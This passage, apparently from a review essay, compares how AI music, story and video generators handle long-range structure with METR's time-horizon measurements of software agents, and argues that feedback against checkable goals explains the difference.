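| Narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| Subplots tie into the overall theme | 21% | 42% |
| Morally ambivalent protagonist | 38% | 59% |

The generated stories are well organised, perhaps too well. They follow a tight chain of cause and effect through a single plotline, while the human authors more often used flashbacks and delayed revelations. Early audio models had almost the opposite fault, since their music drifted and never brought back a chorus. The stories' fault is closer to music models' weakness in development. Claude's stories, for instance, escalated less than those from any other source, much as Chen, Tan and Yang's piano model wrote sections that shared a theme but didn't build towards a chorus.

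Other studies find that generated plots are narrow. *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026) analyses Chinese web fiction using 34 plot functions adapted from Vladimir Propp's study of Russian folk tales, and attributes the dullness of generated fiction more to rigid plot templates than to word choice. *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025) maps the relationships between characters in over 1,200 stories and finds that generated casts are more tightly knit and have less conflict than those in human-written stories.

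The evidence on coherence is less consistent. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reviews experiments in which people and models wrote stories, and concludes that the human stories were less predictable and more cohesive. Russell and colleagues found tighter causal chains in the generated stories. Both results can be true, because cohesion in the experiments included features that differ from causal links, such as how long characters stay in the story.

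None of this shows that next-token prediction causes the narrow plots. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) attributes reduced variety in generated fiction to post-training, the later stage in which developers tune a model with examples and rewards. If that is right, a model may have learned more varied plots than it writes.

Models that write book-length fiction have problems more like those of audio models. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) describes a model with a 256,000-token context that writes a plan and then the chapters. The chapters drew on the plan throughout but followed it less closely as the book went on. When its output was long enough, the model fell into repetition and never recovered. MusicGen's loops look similar, and both models were continuing their own output.

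### Long videos lose track of what they have shown

In video, researchers mostly test whether a character, object or place looks the same when it returns. *GroundShot* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 54 scripts and about 300 shots, some of which go back to an earlier scene or alternate between two timelines. It checks whether a returning place looks the same by masking out the characters and comparing the backgrounds. A return to an earlier scene is the closest thing in video to a returning chorus, but a matching background doesn't show that the story has developed.

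*A²RD* (2026) compared methods on one-minute videos of a single scene and on three- and five-minute videos with several scenes. All the existing methods did notably worse overall on the longer videos, but their scores for narrative coherence rose. The number of scenes changed along with the length, so the comparison can't show which caused the overall drop. These methods cut to a new shot at every segment, which hurts a video of one continuous scene but suits a video with many, so the higher coherence scores may not reflect better storytelling.

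Many of the "long" videos in this research are shorter than a pop song. Each of the 324 scripts in *Advancing Narrative Long Video Generation via Training-Free Identity-Aware Memory* (2026) covers 60 seconds, divided into six segments. *EntityBench* (2026) was designed to track several recurring characters, objects and places at once across many shots, because earlier benchmarks didn't do this at scale. A second of video usually takes far more data than a second of music, so short context windows may explain much of the weakness in long videos, as they did for Jukebox.

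Video researchers have also begun to test their evaluators, which music researchers have hardly done for form. *CineForge* (2026) describes SLVMEval, a benchmark that tests whether automatic evaluators detect controlled damage to long videos.

### Agents finish software tasks that take people days

Software is the main counterexample. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person. For each model, it fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from that time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the predicted chance is one half. If *h* is that length, the curve has the form

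$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where *t* is the human time and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 40 hours and an illustrative $\beta$ of 1, the model has an 80% chance of success only on tasks of 10 hours or less. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the agent works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

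METR also doesn't count a collection of short, independent tasks as a long task. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a problem that can be understood only by knowing what the agent has already tried. Such debugging resembles musical development more closely than a long output made of separate pieces does.

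Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated these measurements for METR in November (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026). *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes how agents wrote a web browser and a C compiler in early 2026, work that would take a person weeks or months. Models also write long mathematical proofs that a program can check step by step.

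The horizons are uncertain. METR's (2026) January set has 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of those 31. Most of the times in the November set are also estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could change a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning 40 hours into 17 or 92, though the doubling time changed by less than 10%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) adds that multiplying human time by the same factor does not always make tasks harder for models by the same amount, since tasks that take people 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models.

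Horizons are much shorter for the work companies give their own agents. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from METR's chart. At 80% success, Faisal reports, the internal horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, while the extrapolated estimates were roughly nine and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. Some of that gap may come from requests nobody could fulfil, an objection Naam discusses. Employees' requests also depend on background knowledge that METR's self-contained tasks don't require.

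Agents built on Transformers, whose training began with next-token prediction, can organise long work with many dependent parts, so music models' trouble with large-scale form does not show that all such models must fail at other long tasks. Something about the task, the tools or the later training must make the difference.

### What does a software agent have that a song generator lacks?

A song generator typically works in one pass, while an agent works through many attempts.

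| | Song in one pass | Software task with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A description, often with lyrics and section labels | A specification that automatic tests can check |
| Draft | An autoregressive model can't change earlier tokens | The agent can edit any file and try again |
| Memory | Music inside the context window | The context window, plus files, notes and error messages |
| Feedback in training | Mostly next-token or denoising loss, sometimes a learned judge | Also rewards for solutions that pass the tests |

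Software and proofs have another advantage over music. A program calls an earlier function by name, and a proof cites an earlier lemma the same way, so the long-range connection is explicit in the text. In most music data, the return of a theme has no such label, so the model has to find the theme in thousands of earlier tokens and determine how to vary it.

External notes are the best-supported way to keep a long text consistent. Without further training, Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, gave a language model a structured record of its characters, past events and what still had to happen. As the stories grew from 10,000 to 100,000 words, neither consistency nor writing quality declined noticeably. The book-writing model, which had its plan in context but no updated record, gradually departed from the plan. The two systems use different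 models and measures, so the comparison is rough. Notes may prevent contradictions, such as a dead character reappearing, but leave the plot just as predictable.

The evidence for revision is weaker. Revision helped more of the *Libretto* agent's pieces pass their checks, but simply trying again might have done as well.

A checkable goal probably matters more than revision or notes. METR's November tests included work that no program can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The newest systems are improving: Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, where models were "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.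 In earlier work, METR also reports that agents' results drop substantially when people judge the whole solution instead of running automatic tests. Agents can revise and take notes in both cases, so revision and notes can't explain that drop.

Checkable goals also allow feedback during training, because a program can score millions of attempts. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, has driven progress in coding and mathematics but is harder to use where success is unclear or slow to confirm. The cleanest test of such feedback comes from music, where rewards taught a small language model to repeat its units exactly in 16-bar tunes. Only the training feedback had changed, since the model still wrote each tune in one pass, without notes or revisions.

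The evidence therefore best supports feedback against a checkable goal as the difference. This also fits the uneven progress in music. Models have improved a lot at bringing back a chorus, which a program can check, but they remain weakest at development, which no program can yet check.

The explanation has gaps, though. METR's judgment tasks are few, and they may be harder than the coding tasks. Agents also struggle with some checkable work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models), even though a company can test the resulting code.

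### Is music a good test of general limits?

Music is useful as a test because a whole piece is short enough to inspect, and a score shows exactly what returned and when. But a poor result is hard to interpret because there is no agreed answer to compare it with, as there is when a program is run against its tests. If a sonata's opening theme returns in an unusual key, that may be a mistake or a good idea. Listeners mostly don't notice the difference, so their ratings can't settle which it is.

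Good results are hard to interpret too, because the user's lyrics and labels often supply the order of the sections. Even without them, a song generator can rely on a template, since many pop songs follow ABABCB or something close to it. A model that has learned this template may do well on pop but be unable to plan an unfamiliar form. Testing models on fugues would only partly solve this problem, because there are far fewer fugues to learn from and failure could reflect a shortage of examples.

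The music and software systems compared here also differ greatly in strength. The language models in Qwen-Music, SongSculpt and YuE have at most 7 billion parameters. The models behind leading software agents are almost certainly much larger, and their developers have spent far more on training them. Suno's models may be closer in scale, but the company hasn't disclosed how it trains them, so we can't trace their successes or faults to a particular training objective.

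A fairer comparison would use one strong model for both kinds of work. An agent could write a sonata movement with the same files, notes and time for revision that it gets for a software task. Trained musicians, told in advance that the questions would concern development, could then judge it against a human movement. *Libretto* comes closest to this, but it had no listening test. If the agent's movements still had weak development, the leading explanation would be missing feedback rather than a lack of tools.
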